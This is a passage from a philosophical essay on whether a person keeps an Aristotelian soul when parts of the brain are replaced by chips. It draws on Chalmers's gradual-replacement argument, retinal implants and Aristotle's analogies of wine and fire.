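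Those who think that the form is lost have to say when this happens. Aristotle says in the *Categories* that a substance doesn't come in degrees, so nobody is more of a human being than anybody else. This suggests that one chip would make the difference, which is the sudden change that Chalmers finds implausible. Aristotle does have a model for such a change. If someone keeps pouring water into wine, the wine gets weaker and eventually becomes water. But the wine tastes watery long before that, whereas the woman seems well throughout. If her soul is a set of powers, it's strange that she could lose it and still be able to do everything that anyone can observe.

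She would still be alive in any case, because her stomach would digest food and her cuts would heal, so she would still have a nutritive soul. On this view she would be something like a plant, although she could hold a conversation.

The view that the chips are tools fits the early stages well. The PRIMA glasses are clearly a tool, and Oderberg could say the same about the chip, as he could about a plastic lens. But a tool needs a user, and each replacement leaves less living brain to serve as the user. So someone who holds this view also has to explain when the user disappears, and has no better answer than someone who holds that the form is lost.

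### From one part to a whole body

The retinal implant shows that some of the parts that help an animal see can be artificial, but it doesn't follow that all of them can be. Any one rope in a thick rope bridge might be replaced with a ribbon, because the other ropes would take the load, but a bridge made entirely of ribbons would collapse.

The retinal chip contributes to sight, since participants' vision improved only with the system. But it does a small part of the work of seeing, and living cells do the rest. Cao mainly doubts that everything a brain does can be reproduced at once. She is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities in restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties matter for them. Reading large letters with a zoom is much closer to such an ability than to having a mind.

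The living body also gives the chip its function. A chip in a patient's retina is for seeing because the retina belongs to somebody who sees, or would see if the retina were healthy. No part could get its function this way in a body made entirely of artificial parts. Perhaps the whole machine could have purposes of its own and give functions to its parts, but an implant can't show this, because the patient already had purposes before the surgery.

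We can also check the result more easily in a patient than in a machine built from scratch. When a patient says she can see a letter again, we have good reason to believe her, because she perceived things before the operation and knows what seeing is like. The machine has no such history. Even in Chalmers's example, a person whose brain had been replaced with silicon would report that nothing had changed whether or not anything had, because the chips would produce the same reports either way.

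Aristotle's comparison with fire suggests a further reason for caution. He says that adding logs to a burning fire makes it grow, while setting separate logs alight starts a new one. Replacing an animal's parts one by one is like adding logs, because the animal already has a soul when the first new part is added, whereas building a machine with a mind would be like lighting a new fire.

Chalmers would answer that a system's history makes no difference, because two systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. This seems right about fire, which burns the same way however it started. But it helps only if silicon can support experience at all. The retinal implant doesn't show that it can, because the patient's living body could already perceive and still does most of what perceiving requires.
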